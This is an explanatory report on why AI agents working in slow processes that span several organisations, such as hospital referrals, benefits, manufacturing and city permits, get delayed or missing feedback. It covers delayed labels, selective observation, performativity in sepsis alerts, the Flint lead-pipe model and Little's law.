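# Feedback and observability for AI agents in slow processes that span several organisations

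## What is a feedback loop, and what does an agent lose without one?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools or other systems to carry out a task over several steps, with limited human direction. Hospitals, government departments, manufacturers and cities have begun to give agents work that clerks and caseworkers used to do, from sorting requests to booking appointments. Much of that work is part of processes that take months and pass from one organisation to another. For example, a family doctor refers a patient, a laboratory tests her blood, a hospital treats her and an insurer or public fund pays the bill. Whoever starts such a process may find out late, or never, how it ended.

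A feedback loop returns the result of an action to whoever chooses the next one. In a heated room, the thermostat turns the boiler on, the air warms, a sensor registers the change and the thermostat turns the boiler off. Without the sensor, the boiler would keep running after the room was warm. AI agents work on the same principle. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (Su, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 conference talks by people who build and deploy agents. It lists the "reasoning-action-observation loop" as a foundational pattern, in which the agent chooses a step, carries it out with a tool, reads what the tool returns and uses that to choose the next step. Conference speakers tend to show their successes, and a language model did the first sorting of the transcripts, but neither weakness matters much for a point this basic.

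The tool's output may have little to do with the outcome, which is the real-world result the process exists to produce, such as a patient's recovery or a correct benefit payment. Some agents get early evidence about the outcome, but others get little more than confirmation that their request was received.

### A coding agent and a referral agent

Coding agents get better feedback than many other agents. When a programmer asks one to fix a bug, it edits the code and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that check whether the software behaves as intended. Seconds later it has a list of which tests passed and failed, often with the line where each failure occurred, and it can try again.

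Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 first repairs are wrong, and that the tests catch 18 of those 20 and never fail a correct repair. Then 82 repairs pass, of which 2 are faulty, so a repair that passes has about a 2.4% chance of being wrong, compared with 20% before testing. The agent retries the other 18, which takes a few seconds each.

In this invented example, a hospital's agent sorts 400 referrals a day into an urgent queue and a routine queue. It wrongly marks 2% of them as routine, so eight patients a day who need an urgent appointment do not get one. It makes no other kind of error, and each mistake comes to light after 90 days.

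After every decision, the booking software sends the agent the same confirmation whether the agent chose the right queue or the wrong one, so the chance of an error remains 2% after the confirmation arrives. The agent completes its loop of reasoning, action and observation 400 times a day without observing anything that shows whether a patient is in the right queue. A better model might make fewer than eight mistakes a day, but it still could not use the confirmations to find them.

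The feedback delay is the time from an action until someone who can change the agent's behaviour learns the outcome. The comparable wait for the coding agent's tests is a few seconds. The referral agent's delay is 90 days, and it keeps sorting during that time.

### One referral, four organisations

In one of the eight, a family doctor sees a woman of 60 on day 0 who is tired and has lost weight. The doctor takes a blood sample and sends a brief referral letter to the hospital, where the agent reads it that afternoon and places her in the routine queue. The doctor's screen shows that the hospital has accepted the referral, but not which queue she is in.

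On day 2 the laboratory finds severe anaemia and reports it to the doctor who ordered the test. Nobody at the laboratory knows that a referral exists. The doctor reads the result, remembers that the referral letter has already gone, and assumes that the hospital is dealing with it. Hospital staff see a routine patient whose wait is well within the target.

On day 90 a specialist examines her and finds a tumour that should have been seen within two weeks. In this example the specialist tells the team running the agent that same day, though in practice a busy clinician might write only to the family doctor. The funder gets a bill for the appointment around day 120 and a larger one for surgery some time later. The billing codes record what the hospital did but nothing about the queue.

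Each of these records is accurate, and the mistake shows up only when someone compares them. Anyone who had compared the letter, the agent's choice and the blood result on day 2 would have had strong grounds to move her. The blood result could have served as a proxy measure, an early measurement that stands in for an outcome not yet known. The coding agent's tests are also a proxy, since the programmer ultimately wants software that works for its users. The blood result would have been an imperfect proxy, because many anaemic patients have no tumour and some patients with tumours have normal blood. It existed 88 days before the diagnosis, but neither the agent nor the hospital could read it where it was stored.

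### Two meanings of observability

Engineers have a word for how much someone can learn about a system without looking inside it, and they use it in two ways.

The older sense comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, where Rudolf Kalman introduced it around 1960. A system is observable if its internal state can, in principle, be calculated from its outputs over a stretch of time. Suppose the routine queue holds 100 patients, some of whom belong there and some of whom do not, and that staff can see only the total. Suppose also that no new patients join, and that each week 10% of the properly placed patients leave the queue while 50% of the misplaced ones do, because they get worse and turn up in the emergency department. A week later the total is 82. With *p* for the properly placed and *m* for the misplaced at the start, staff can write

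*p* + *m* = 100 and 0.9*p* + 0.5*m* = 82,

which gives *p* = 80 and *m* = 20. Two readings of the total have revealed a split that neither reading contained. If both groups left at 10% a week, the total would run 100, 90, 81 whatever the split, and no amount of watching would help. Control theorists have a general test for this. For a system whose state has *n* parts and changes by a fixed matrix *A* at each step, and whose outputs are a fixed combination *C* of those parts, they stack the rows of *C*, *CA* and so on up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹. The system is observable exactly when that stack has rank *n*. Here the rows are (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.5), which are independent; with equal leaving rates they become (1, 1) and (0.9, 0.9), which are not. The invented hospital is in the bad case, since a misplaced patient waits her 90 days like everybody else and the length of the queue carries no sign of her.

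In software operations, observability means being able to work out what a running program is doing, and why, from the data it emits. These data are mostly logs of events, measurements such as response times, and traces. A trace is a time-ordered record of the steps in one case, linked by a shared identifier. Practitioners use "observability" in the same sense when they talk about agents. For example, the speakers in Su and colleagues' study described needing "glue" toolkits for observability and workflow management.

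In the referral example, the hospital's software could be observable even if its patients' situation was not. The hospital could keep a complete trace of all 400 decisions, with every letter the agent read and every confirmation it received, and still be unable to pick out the eight. For a process that spans several organisations, the useful meaning of observability is close to the older of the two senses: how far someone can work out the state of the process, including the patients, from the records about it.

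### What people use feedback for

People use feedback to correct the current case, to stop a faulty system, and to improve the next version. Each use requires different information, and a process can provide the information for one use but none for the others.

To correct a single case, someone has to know whose it is and find out about the error soon enough. If the woman telephones in the third week to ask why she has heard nothing, a receptionist may reread the letter and correct the error by moving her to the urgent queue. But unless the receptionist also reports that the agent put her in the wrong queue, the people who run the agent learn nothing from her case, and the other seven patients from the same day stay where they are.

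A manager can decide to stop a system without knowing which cases it got wrong. Suppose a faulty software update makes the agent mark nearly every patient as routine. Within days the urgent clinics are half empty, and a manager who notices has enough reason to switch the agent off that afternoon, before anyone knows which patients it misplaced or why. (A steady error rate of 2% is harder to catch, partly because it doesn't empty the clinics.) The manager also needs the authority to switch it off and a procedure to follow. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall*, more than half of US federal agencies are planning agent pilots, but fewer than a third have a documented procedure for a kill switch, a means of shutting a system down at once. In the other agencies, staff could get a warning in time and have no instructions for acting on it.

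To improve the next version, developers need records that match what the agent saw at the time with what it chose and what the right choice turned out to be. These records can still be useful after 90 days or a year, as long as new referrals resemble the old ones. A yearly audit could supply them, but it might do nothing for the patients it covered. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that audits and periodic approvals "operate too late in the decision cycle" when a government system keeps adjusting itself. He supports this with a hypothetical city rather than measurements. His argument is persuasive when the aim is to rescue a case or halt a system, but he undervalues what the builders of a replacement can learn from a late audit.

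### Where agents are at work in 2026

Executives at large US health systems told Becker's Hospital Review, a trade magazine, that most of their agents do administrative jobs. At Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, an agent triages every incoming IT incident ticket. It handled more than 150,000 in five months, or about a thousand a day, well above the volume of the invented referral agent. Its feedback loop is presumably also far shorter, because a technician who opens a ticket meant for another team can send it back the same day. Another Intermountain agent adjusts job advertisements in response to hiring results, so its feedback loop includes an outcome.

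Health systems have been more cautious about using agents in clinical work. An executive at Northwestern Medicine described high-stakes clinical uses as "still in the first inning", and Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth, in Arizona, was using agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but had not extended them beyond those departments. On 20 October, Bruce (2026), in *The AI tools health systems still won’t deploy*, reported on AI uses that technology leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and elsewhere still ruled out. The executives quoted by Becker's attribute their caution to the stakes and the low tolerance for error. Feedback delay would favour the same choices, and the two explanations are hard to separate because administrative work tends to be quicker to check and its errors tend to be less harmful.

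Survey figures on AI agents in healthcare depend heavily on the question asked. Becker's Hospital Review's *43% of healthcare leaders piloting agentic AI* covers research by Microsoft and the Health Management Academy, published early in 2026, in which 43% of respondents were piloting or testing agents and only 3% had them in live workflows. Its *85% of healthcare leaders plan to boost agentic AI investment* reports on Deloitte's September 2025 survey of 100 technology executives, half of them at insurers, in which 61% said they were already building or implementing agent projects. The 3% figure is the better guide to how many organisations were using agents for real work at the time, though it is now most of a year old.

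The government of the United Arab Emirates announced in April that AI agents would deliver half of its services within two years. It promised to introduce them in phases and to assess their performance and impact continuously. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) also quotes the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, as saying that the government will judge its departments by speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI. Speed of adoption is a weak measure of how well a public service does its job, because a ministry could adopt agents quickly and still pay the wrong benefits. In an opinion piece against the plan, Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister, call speed of adoption "a vendor's metric" and warn that an agent's mistake can reach thousands of people before anyone notices.

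On 25 November the UAE Cabinet approved a full strategy, which keeps the 50% target and adds others, including a 90% improvement in the quality and accuracy of government outputs. Officials can measure that improvement only if they find out which outputs were wrong. Mira, the agent through which people are to reach government services, will not be available to the public until March 2027, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). It is unclear how much autonomy the 50% target will involve. A finance-company technology chief quoted in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* thought the target achievable if it counts services that AI only assists, but thought fully autonomous decisions in complex areas were still constrained.

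There are plenty of figures on AI in manufacturing, but few on agents. Snowflake, which sells data systems, surveyed 2,050 business leaders, about 300 of them in manufacturing. Its *製造業がエージェント型AIでオペレーショナルROIを最大化する方法* (a Japanese-language article on the returns from agents in manufacturing) reports that 51% of the manufacturers planned to have agents in production within 12 months. The same manufacturers kept 67% of their data in unconnected databases, spreadsheets and files. Express Computer's *Infosys Manufacturing Tech Index* summarises a separate survey of 650 manufacturing executives, which found roughly 60% of AI projects of all kinds still in planning, proof of concept or pilot. That is a reason to treat the 51% with some caution.

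Cities are using AI most visibly on building permits, where the systems mainly check applications and people make the decisions. Honolulu officials say a tool called CivCheck cut the average number of review cycles for small residential projects from 3.4 to 1.4, according to Sequeira's *Some cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting*. Seattle found the same tool 87% accurate at judging whether applications were complete, and as of June was not ready to adopt it fully. Review cycles can be counted quickly, but it takes years to learn whether the finished building is safe. Many of these tools are not agents, although the American Planning Association's *PAS QuickNotes 116* describes plan-review systems in San José and Los Angeles as "agentic workflows". It also mentions pilots of adaptive traffic signals in Maricopa County, Arizona.

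Raleigh, North Carolina, has gone further with its internal help desk. According to the supplier's own announcement, ServiceNow's *Raleigh, North Carolina, reduces IT service desk costs by 66%*, AI agents there resolve nearly half of city employees' IT support requests without staff, and 98% of tickets reach the right team on first contact. The other 2% are misrouted, the same share as in the invented hospital, but in Raleigh the wrong team can send the ticket back. The city next plans to connect the agents to a portal that serves nearly 500,000 residents.

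## Why is feedback slow, partial or absent in these sectors?

In the invented hospital, 90 days pass before the people running the agent hear about the woman in the wrong queue. Delay is the most obvious reason for missing feedback, but there are three others. Sometimes the outcome can be seen only if staff handle the case in a particular way. Sometimes the decision changes the outcome that would have shown whether it was right. And sometimes the outcome is in the records of another organisation, which has no reason, or no permission, to share it.

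### Time

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, write *t* for the moment of a prediction and Δ for the delay before the true answer arrives, which can differ from case to case. On day *T*, the people running a system know the answers only for cases in which *t* + Δ ≤ *T*. For a process that spans several organisations, it helps to split the delay into parts:

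Δ = *e* + *d* + *r*.

*e* is the time until the outcome occurs, *d* is the further time until somebody notices it, and *r* is the time until someone who can change the system hears about it. In the woman's case, *e* was zero because she already had the tumour when the agent read her letter. The 90 days were all *d*, the wait for a specialist to look. For a system that predicts whether a patient will survive 30 days, *e* alone can be 30 days.

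*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), a preprint that draws on earlier research, gives typical feedback delays of days or weeks for card fraud and months to years for insurance claims and clinical outcomes. A fraudulent purchase on a stolen card may go unnoticed until the cardholder reads her statement at the end of the month. Repairs, medical reports and disputes delay insurance claims. A blood test can confirm some diagnoses in a day, but a missed cancer can take years to become apparent.

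Feedback on factory inspection can be much quicker, because a worker with a gauge can check a camera's result for a part within minutes. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* notes that many of the charts hospitals use to track quality came from manufacturing, where data are more uniform and staff have more control over how they collect them. But a defect that inspection misses may not be discovered until a customer's product fails months or years later.

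In card fraud detection, part of the feedback is assumed. Customers report purchases they did not make but don't confirm genuine ones, so analysts treat a payment as genuine if nobody has reported it after customers have had time to complain. If a cardholder overlooks a fraudulent payment, the decision to allow it is recorded as correct.

Uneven delays also make early results misleading. Suppose an insurer's agent settles 1,000 claims. Of these, 900 are simple, and within a month the insurer knows that the agent got 9 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. The other 100 lead to disputes that take two years to resolve, and the agent got 20 of those wrong. Once the disputes are resolved, the measured error rate rises to 2.9% (29 errors in 1,000 claims), even though the agent did not get worse, because its hardest cases were the last to be resolved.

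### Selective observation

A benefits office that pays a claim can audit it later to check whether the claimant was entitled to the money. If the office refuses the claim, it has no payment to audit, and it may never learn that it should have paid unless the applicant appeals. This is selective observation, where the decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. Prati and de Faria give credit and medical screening as examples, since outcomes are known only for the people the lender or clinic accepts.

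Let *A* = 1 if the office pays and *A* = 0 if it refuses, and let *W* stand for a wrong decision. The overall error rate is

P(*W*) = P(*W* | *A* = 1) P(*A* = 1) + P(*W* | *A* = 0) P(*A* = 0).

Audits of paid claims measure the error rate among payments, but not among refusals. Suppose the office pays 900 claims out of 1,000 and a full audit finds that 45 of the 900 were wrong. The 100 refusals may all have been right or all have been wrong, so the overall error rate could be anything from 4.5% to 14.5%. Appeals would narrow this range a little, but the people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused, as they may have stronger cases or better advice.

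Advice can hide outcomes in the same way. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates a model that predicts laboratory results and advises doctors against ordering a test when its confidence is high. The cancelled tests are the easiest to predict, so the model looks worse than it is when judged on the tests that go ahead. In the simulation, the researchers withheld 5% of the alerts at random, so that a few of the easy tests went ahead anyway. By counting each of those tests as 20, they recovered the model's true performance. A hospital would find it much harder to justify withholding warnings about a dangerous infection than alerts like these, where the worst result is an unnecessary blood test.

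### Digging for lead in Flint

In April 2014 officials switched Flint, Michigan, to river water without the treatment that stops pipes from corroding, and lead leached into the drinking water. The city later set out to replace its hazardous service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water main. Its records, on more than 100,000 old index cards, were incomplete and often wrong, so crews had to dig to find out what a buried pipe was made of.

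*ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) reports that 33 of the 36 homes in the pilot had hazardous pipes. Officials had chosen the pilot homes for risk factors such as high lead readings, pregnant women and young children. In the next phase, crews found lead at 165 of 171 homes (96%), although the city's records had suggested 40%. By the end of that phase, the city had dug up pipes at about 250 homes, all in three neighbourhoods it had picked because it expected to find lead there.

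From the records and these early digs, the researchers estimated that Flint needed between 20,600 and 37,100 replacements, which was probably too high. Crews had found about 7,800 hazardous lines by the end of 2018, and one of the researchers then estimated that 5,000 to 6,100 were left, for a total of about 13,000 to 14,000. Vacant homes may explain some of the gap, since about a third of the city's homes were empty and the two estimates may have counted them differently. A sample of homes chosen for their lead would also raise an estimate.

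The researchers built a model that estimated the probability that each home had a hazardous pipe. Its inputs included the home's age, value and location, water tests, and the old records. For areas with few digs, a second statistical layer moved the estimate towards the city-wide pattern. Under the replacement rule, crews went to the homes with the highest probabilities. The inspection rule chose homes partly at random, favouring those with uncertain estimates. Crews inspected these homes with a hydrovac, a truck that loosens soil with water and sucks it up to expose the pipe. An inspection could cost as little as $250, against $2,500 to $5,000 for a full excavation. The results of both kinds of visit went back into the model.

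The random inspections mattered because crews replacing pipes would rarely have dug at a home that the model had wrongly rated as safe. Pavement blocked 20% to 25% of the inspections, and some of the small holes missed lead. Officials gave the researchers wide discretion over where to inspect, but Abernethy and colleagues acknowledge that the model had less influence on where crews replaced pipes, which was a more political choice.

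Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), a reprint of Alexis Madrigal's reporting for The Atlantic, says that crews checked 8,833 homes through 2017 and replaced pipes at 6,228, or 70%. The city then hired a national engineering firm, AECOM, which did not use the model's predictions. By mid-December 2018 crews had explored another 10,531 properties and found lead at 1,567, or 15%. Accounts of Flint sometimes give the earlier rate as 80%. Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (2019) that it was around 80% to 82% "early on", while the programme's former head said that it passed 80% in the last few months of 2017. The 70% figure is the fairer comparison with a whole year's work.

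Other things changed besides the model. The mayor wanted crews to work in every ward and at every house on selected blocks, partly because residents asked why a neighbour's pipe had been dug up and theirs had not. The 2017 crews had also started in the areas with the most lead, but many lead pipes remained. Between January and August 2018, crews dug at 163 homes in the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted lead 80% of the time, and found it at 156. In the Second Ward they investigated 1,220 homes and found it at 46. Poor targeting therefore seems to explain most of the fall better than a shortage of lead pipes does.

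The 2018 digs also tested the model in places where crews following it would not have dug. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) compares the model's predictions with what crews found in each voting precinct. In the precinct with the most digs, the model predicted lead at 14% of homes, and crews found none in 417 attempts. In another it predicted 35%, and crews found 35% in 318 attempts. Across the five most heavily dug precincts, the prediction was too high in four and never too low. If crews had followed the model, the city would have had far less evidence about how well it performed where it predicted little lead.

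That evidence was expensive. Webb and colleagues put the cost at $5,000 for a replacement and $3,000 for a dig that finds nothing to replace. If a share *h* of digs finds a hazardous pipe, the cost of each pipe replaced is

5,000 + 3,000 × (1/*h* − 1) dollars.

That comes to about $6,300 at 70% and $22,000 at 15%. The second figure is somewhat too high for 2018, because crews used the cheaper hydrovac for part of the year. The city went back to the model in 2019 after a lawsuit, and the share of digs where crews found lead nearly returned to its earlier level. Webb and colleagues built the model and have an interest in its success, but their account is based on public excavation data.

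### Performativity

A hospital alert is meant to change what happens to the patient, unlike a weather forecast, which does not change the weather. Researchers call it performativity when acting on a prediction changes the outcome people would use to judge it.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, is the standard medical example. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes a system called TREWS, which estimates the probability that a patient would go into septic shock with standard care alone. But when an alert leads to extra treatment, the hospital can record only whether the patient goes into shock with that treatment, not whether she would have done so without it.

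Suppose an alert picks out 100 patients, all of whom would go into shock under standard care. Staff treat them all, and 60 recover without going into shock. The hospital's records show 40 correct alerts and 60 apparent false alarms, although every alert was right. If developers trained a new version on those records, it might rate patients like the 60 as low-risk, and staff who relied on it could stop giving such patients the treatment that prevented shock in the 60.

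*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) describes how clinicians' responses distort the checks on models already in use. Statistical corrections exist, but they depend on assumptions about why staff treated some patients and not others, so the problem is still open.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known dispute over a sepsis alert concerns the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health records company Epic Systems released in 2018 and hundreds of US hospitals adopted. It scored each patient's risk from 0 to 100 throughout their stay. Studies of such models usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not. If two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and two without it score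 6 and 2, the patient with sepsis has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. The study used each patient's highest score up to a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier. With every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. With only the scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62. It fell to 0.47 when the study also excluded scores from after the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. With that last restriction, only 5% of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, about the same as the 4.9% across all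 stays.

In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the patient's score. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. It is the reverse of performativity, in which an alert changes the treatment. In both cases, the evidence about how well the model works partly reflects what the doctors did.

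Hospitals know less about a patient early in her stay, so leakage does not explain the whole drop in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. The AUROC of the researchers' simple comparison model, which ignored doctors' orders, also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Results differed between hospitals, and outside tests of the original model produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

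Epic released a second version in 2022, and the 2024 findings do not apply to it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The range was still 0.80 to 0.90 when only scores from before staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis were counted, so most of the second version's accuracy does not depend on doctors' orders. False alarms remained common. At a threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

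Performativity remains a problem in the new study, because the alerts were live while the researchers collected their data. Their definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders can help make a patient count as a case, which would make the model look better than it is. Selective observation is also a problem, because patients whose sepsis nobody treated do not count as cases. Wong and colleagues note that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch, and that all four systems had already been using alerts from the first version. The steady rate is only partly reassuring, since alerts could prevent some cases and add others to the records. A silent trial, in which a hospital records a system's outputs on live patients but does not use them, would have avoided performativity. The researchers considered one for both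 versions but rejected it because the hospitals depended on the alerts.

Even the recorded onset time is questionable. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7 hours before onset as defined by Sepsis-3, the definition that Wong and colleagues used. A model can therefore warn staff before the recorded onset and still be later than they would have wanted.

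### Ownership

In the invented referral, the hospital never saw the woman's blood result, although the result was on time and nobody's decision had hidden or altered it. The problem was *r* in the earlier formula, which is infinite if no one ever passes the result on, however small *e* and *d* are. To use another organisation's evidence, the hospital needs permission to see it, an identifier that links the two records, and someone whose job is to match them.

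Privacy law can prevent feedback, but less often than people may assume. US health privacy rules generally let providers share records for treatment without a patient's written authorisation, so the laboratory could probably have sent the result to the hospital. Using the same records to evaluate or retrain a supplier's model is a harder legal question. Organisations can sometimes avoid moving records. The four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study shared no patient data; each ran the same analysis on its own records, and the researchers compared the results.

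Cost is often an obstacle too, because following up outcomes takes staff time. *From Algorithm to Bedside* says that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated and that few organisations fund re-evaluation. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of the healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration came with plans for monitoring after release. An organisation without such a plan may fail to collect evidence that it could legally have.

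Organisations also keep records from each other for commercial reasons, although this is harder to document. Solozobov mentions that one method for detecting when fraud models become less accurate relies on Mastercard data unavailable to outside researchers. In manufacturing, a parts supplier may not want a customer to see its defect rates, and the customer may not want to reveal how many of its products fail.

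Flint had this problem as well. AECOM's project manager told Madrigal that his firm had received only a "heat map" of the city. Schwartz said that his team had offered its full database, with a probability for each address. According to a court declaration, he emailed the manager five times between January and May 2018 and got no answer. Webb and colleagues write that the firm did have the predictions. Either way, the contract had moved to a new company with no overlap between the old and new teams. *Flint Map Shows Progress, Reveals Where Lead Likely Remains*, from NRDC, the environmental group that sued the city, describes feedback that did reach the researchers. The city gave them its inspection results, which they used to update the model and show where to look next.

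### Faster computers and better data links

The referral agent reads a letter in seconds. A computer ten times faster would save most of those seconds but would not shorten the 90 days, because the patient is waiting for a specialist. Extra computing power also cannot show what would have happened if a refused applicant had been accepted or an untreated patient had been treated.

Computers can help when the evidence exists but nobody has read it. AECOM expected a digital copy of Flint's handwritten pipe records in January 2018 but, according to its project manager, did not get it until May. Better software might have saved those four months. But Webb and colleagues found that many of the city's records were wrong nearly half the time, so crews would still have had to dig to check the pipes.

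A data link shortens *r*, and sometimes shortens *d* by revealing a useful clue. An automatic copy of the woman's blood result could have led the hospital to see her weeks earlier. Links can also reduce selective observation when the missing fact is on file elsewhere. For example, tax records might show that a refused applicant's income was low enough to qualify for a benefit. But if nobody made a loan, there are no repayments for a lender to look up. Someone has to create the missing evidence, as Flint did by inspecting homes at random.

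The table gives typical examples of the four causes in each sector, and of what a data link could do.

| Sector | Time | Selective observation | Performativity | Ownership | Where a data link would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Survival and late diagnoses take months or years | A test that nobody orders has no result | Treatment prevents the event that an alert predicted | Doctors, laboratories, hospitals and insurers keep separate records | Test results and later diagnoses could reach the team that made the referral decision |
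| Public services | Audits and appeals can take months | Offices rarely learn what happened to people they refused | A fraud warning makes a claimant correct the claim | Tax, benefits and local offices hold different facts about one person | Income records could expose some wrong refusals and wrong payments |
| Manufacturing | Inspection takes minutes, but failures in use can take years | A scrapped part never shows whether it would have worked | Early maintenance prevents the predicted breakdown | Suppliers hold production data and customers hold failure data | Warranty claims could reach the supplier with the part's serial number |
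| Cities | A building's weaknesses may take years to appear | A buried pipe stays unknown until a crew digs | Drivers avoid a predicted traffic jam, so it never forms | Contractors, utilities and departments keep their own files | Inspection results could reach whoever chooses the next site |

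## What happens when an agent keeps acting before results are known?

The agent in the invented hospital sorts 400 referrals a day and gets 2% of them wrong, which is eight mistakes a day. Each mistake takes 90 days to surface. By the time the first eight do, the agent has made 36,000 decisions, and about 720 of them are wrong. All 36,000 are unverified decisions, meaning the agent has carried them out but nobody knows their outcomes yet.

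### How unverified decisions pile up

A result from queueing theory, Little's law, gives the size of the pile. Little and Graves, in *Little's Law*, describe it as a link between how many items are waiting and how long they wait, through the rate at which they arrive. In symbols,

*L* = *λW*,

where *L* is the average number of items outstanding, *λ* is the number that arrive per day and *W* is the average number of days each one stays.

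*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* uses a supermarket that is open 16 hours a day to explain why the law holds. Suppose 1,600 customers come in during the day and stay half an hour each. Together they spend 800 hours in the shop, so on average there are 50 people inside. Multiplying the arrival rate of 100 an hour by the half-hour stay also gives 50. The same calculation works for decisions waiting for an outcome, whether they arrive evenly or in bursts.

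The hospital's agent handles 400 referrals a day and each outcome takes 90 days to arrive, so 400 × 90 = 36,000 decisions are unverified at any time. To keep that number to 1,000, the hospital could give the agent only about 11 referrals a day (1,000 / 90). If staff could settle every case on day 2, when the laboratory reports, the same cap would allow 500 referrals a day. Some outcomes never arrive, and those decisions accumulate without limit. If one in 20 of the 400 daily referrals never led to a report, the number of unverified decisions would grow by 20 a day for as long as the agent ran.

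Difficult cases are also overrepresented among unverified decisions because they take longer to verify. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example settles the same mix of 1,000 claims every month, 900 simple and 100 disputed. Simple claims take a month to verify and disputed ones take two years, so at any time 900 simple and 2,400 disputed claims are unverified. With the same error rates as before (1% and 20%), about 490 of these 3,300 decisions are wrong, or 15%. A manager who applied the overall error rate of 2.9% would expect fewer than 100 errors.

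### Correcting the same error more than once

Suppose the team running the referral agent repairs it on day 90, and the repair works at once. Reports of misplaced patients will keep coming in at eight a day until day 180, because they concern decisions made before the repair. A team that forgot this might conclude the repair had failed and make another change.

Let *x*(*t*) be the size of an error in week *t*, such as the number of patients the agent sends to the urgent clinic beyond those who belong there. Each week staff adjust a setting to remove a fraction *k* of the error, but their latest figure is *d* weeks old:

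*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k* · *x*(*t* − *d*).

The error shrinks to zero only if *k* is positive and below 2cos(*d*π/(2*d* + 1)). This upper limit on *k* falls quickly as the delay *d* grows. Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, credits the condition to Levin and May and to Kuruklis, and proves a version for two linked quantities.

| Delay *d*, in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
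|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* must be below | 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The next table shows how an excess of 10 patients a week changes when the figures are two weeks old. With *k* = 0.3, the excess overshoots a little and then settles, but with *k* = 0.8 it swings further each time.

| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
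| *k* = 0.3 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 | −1.1 | −2.3 | −2.6 | −2.3 | −1.6 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| *k* = 0.8 | 10 | 2 | −6 | −14 | −15.6 | −10.8 | 0.4 | 12.9 | 21.5 | 21.2 | 10.9 | −6.3 | −23.3 |

With *k* = 0.8, the first correction removes 8 of the 10 extra patients, which is nearly right. But the next two reports still show the old excess of 10, so staff remove another 8 each time, and by week 3 the clinic is 14 patients short. With up-to-date figures, the same *k* would have cut the excess to 2, then 0.4, then 0.08.

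When *k* is exactly at the limit, the error rises and falls indefinitely, repeating every 4*d* + 2 steps. For staff who adjust a setting every day from 90-day-old results, the limit is about 0.017 and the cycle lasts 362 days. They could easily mistake this cycle for a seasonal pattern in illness.

Staff can correct faster if they keep a list of the changes they have already made. If the latest report shows an excess of 10 and they have since removed 8, only 2 are left to remove. Subtracting recent corrections turns *x*(*t* − *d*) into *x*(*t*), and the limit on *k* goes back to 2. But this works only if staff know how much each change achieved and nothing else has changed in the meantime. Factory engineers who adjust machines from late measurements have the same problem.

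### What delay costs a system that learns

A fixed *k* is a crude way to use results. A learning system can compare several ways of doing a job and gradually favour the one that works best. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) worked out how much reward such a system can lose when results are delayed. They measured this loss as regret, the total reward from the best single choice in hindsight minus the total reward the system earned. Regret depends on *G*, the largest number of results outstanding at any one time.

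In the easier of their two settings, there are a fixed number of choices, and chance alone determines how well each one does, with odds that never change. After *n* decisions,

E[*R*ₙ] ≤ E[*R*ₙ⁰] + Σ Δᵢ E[*G*ᵢ].

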